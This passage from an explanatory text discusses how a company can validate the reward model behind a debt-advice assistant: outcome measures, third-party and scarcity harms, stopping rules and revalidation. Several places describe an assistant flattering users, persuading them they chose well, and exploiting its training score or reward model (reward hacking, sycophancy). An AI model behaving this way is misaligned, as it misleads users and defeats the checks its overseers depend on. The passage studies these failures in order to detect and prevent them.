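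The outcome measure is also imperfect. A flattering assistant may lower reported regret by persuading people that they chose well. The company therefore needs several outcome measures that are likely to err in different ways, and it should keep at least one out of training. If it trains the assistant to reduce reported regret, that becomes another score the assistant can exploit and can't serve as an independent check.

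### Harm to people nobody asked

The tests so far have involved only raters, users and experts. Advice about debt also affects partners, relatives who lend money and other people who need the same help, none of whom chose between answers A and B. An assistant could do well on every test with users by telling them to borrow from a sister who can't afford to lend. To find such harm, the company can list the people affected by each common kind of advice and interview some of them. These interviews may matter more if the assistant flatters its users. Cheng and colleagues, whose Reddit data Lamparth and colleagues used, reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI reduces people's intentions to help others and promotes dependence.

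Some harm appears only when many people use the assistant. Suppose a town has 400 users and a free counsellor with 40 appointments a month, fewer than people want. The company gives half the users a new assistant that is better at getting them to book. They get 30 of the appointments and the other half get 10, so the new assistant seems to triple the booking rate, from 5 to 15 percent. When everyone has the new assistant, there are still only 40 appointments, so 10 percent of users get one, just as before the test. The extra appointments in the test all came from the other half of the users. The company could have discovered this by assigning whole towns to one assistant or the other, and by asking the counsellor whether people facing eviction now wait longer.

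### When bad consequences count against the score

If using the score does harm, the score may be invalid, or the company may be using a valid score badly. The *Standards* count a bad consequence against validity only if it traces back to a fault in the measure. Borsboom and colleagues' definition leaves consequences out altogether, since validity depends only on whether usefulness causes differences in the score. If the assistant recommends harmful loans because the score rewards praise, the fault is in the score on both views. With the shortage of appointments, the score may correctly show that each person would be better off seeing the counsellor, and the harm comes from giving everyone the same advice.

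The company can often tell which case applies by changing how it measures usefulness while still using the measure in the same way. For a sample of questions, it could select the assistant's answers using users' own delayed choices instead of the reward model. If the harm disappears, the reward model was probably at fault. If it remains, either the company's definition of usefulness leaves something out or the use is harmful however well the company measures usefulness.

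Calling the second case "misuse" shouldn't excuse the company. In Kane's approach, the argument for training an assistant includes the claim that people will be better off. The example of the crowded counsellor refutes that claim, even if every score is correct. Keeping the two questions separate is still useful, because retraining the reward model won't fix a shortage of appointments.

### Stopping, revising and validating again

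The company should write its stopping rule before training begins, since a rising score makes it tempting to continue. A sensible rule is to collect fresh judgments at fixed intervals and stop when they fall clearly below their best level while the score is still rising. *Rubric Dropout* explains that this pattern is informative because a constant bias in a judge shifts that judge's whole curve up or down but can't make one curve rise while the other falls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends acting earlier, when quality is still acceptable and the score is still rising but tracks independent judgments less closely.

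After stopping, the company will want to go back to the best version, but picking the one with the highest score introduces another error, because that score tends to overstate how much users prefer it. Suppose there are ten versions, users prefer each of them to the old assistant 65 percent of the time, and the company tests each with 400 users. By chance alone, the highest score will be about 69 percent on average. The company should therefore test the chosen version again with new users before reporting a figure.

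If the reward model is at fault, the company usually collects comparisons of the trained assistant's own answers and trains the reward model on those too. This adds evidence about the kinds of answers the assistant learned to give during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such rounds slow overoptimization but bring smaller gains each time. Each revision can also move the fault elsewhere, so the company has to retest the qualities it didn't mean to change.

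Evidence also goes out of date when nobody has touched the reward model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a test sample can remain consistent with itself while losing touch with current work. The company could set out in advance what each kind of change requires:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new language model, or stronger training | Train a new policy and compare scores with fresh judgments |
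| Any edit to the reward model | The same, with separate measures of length, confidence and flattery |
| A new group of users or kind of question | The checks on the definition and the ratings, then delayed choices by those users |
| A new law, fee or type of loan | Delayed choices with the new costs in view |
| No known change | Delayed choices by a small random sample of users every month |

Until the company has repeated the relevant tests, it can go back to the use its existing evidence supports, such as sorting drafts for a counsellor who reads every one.
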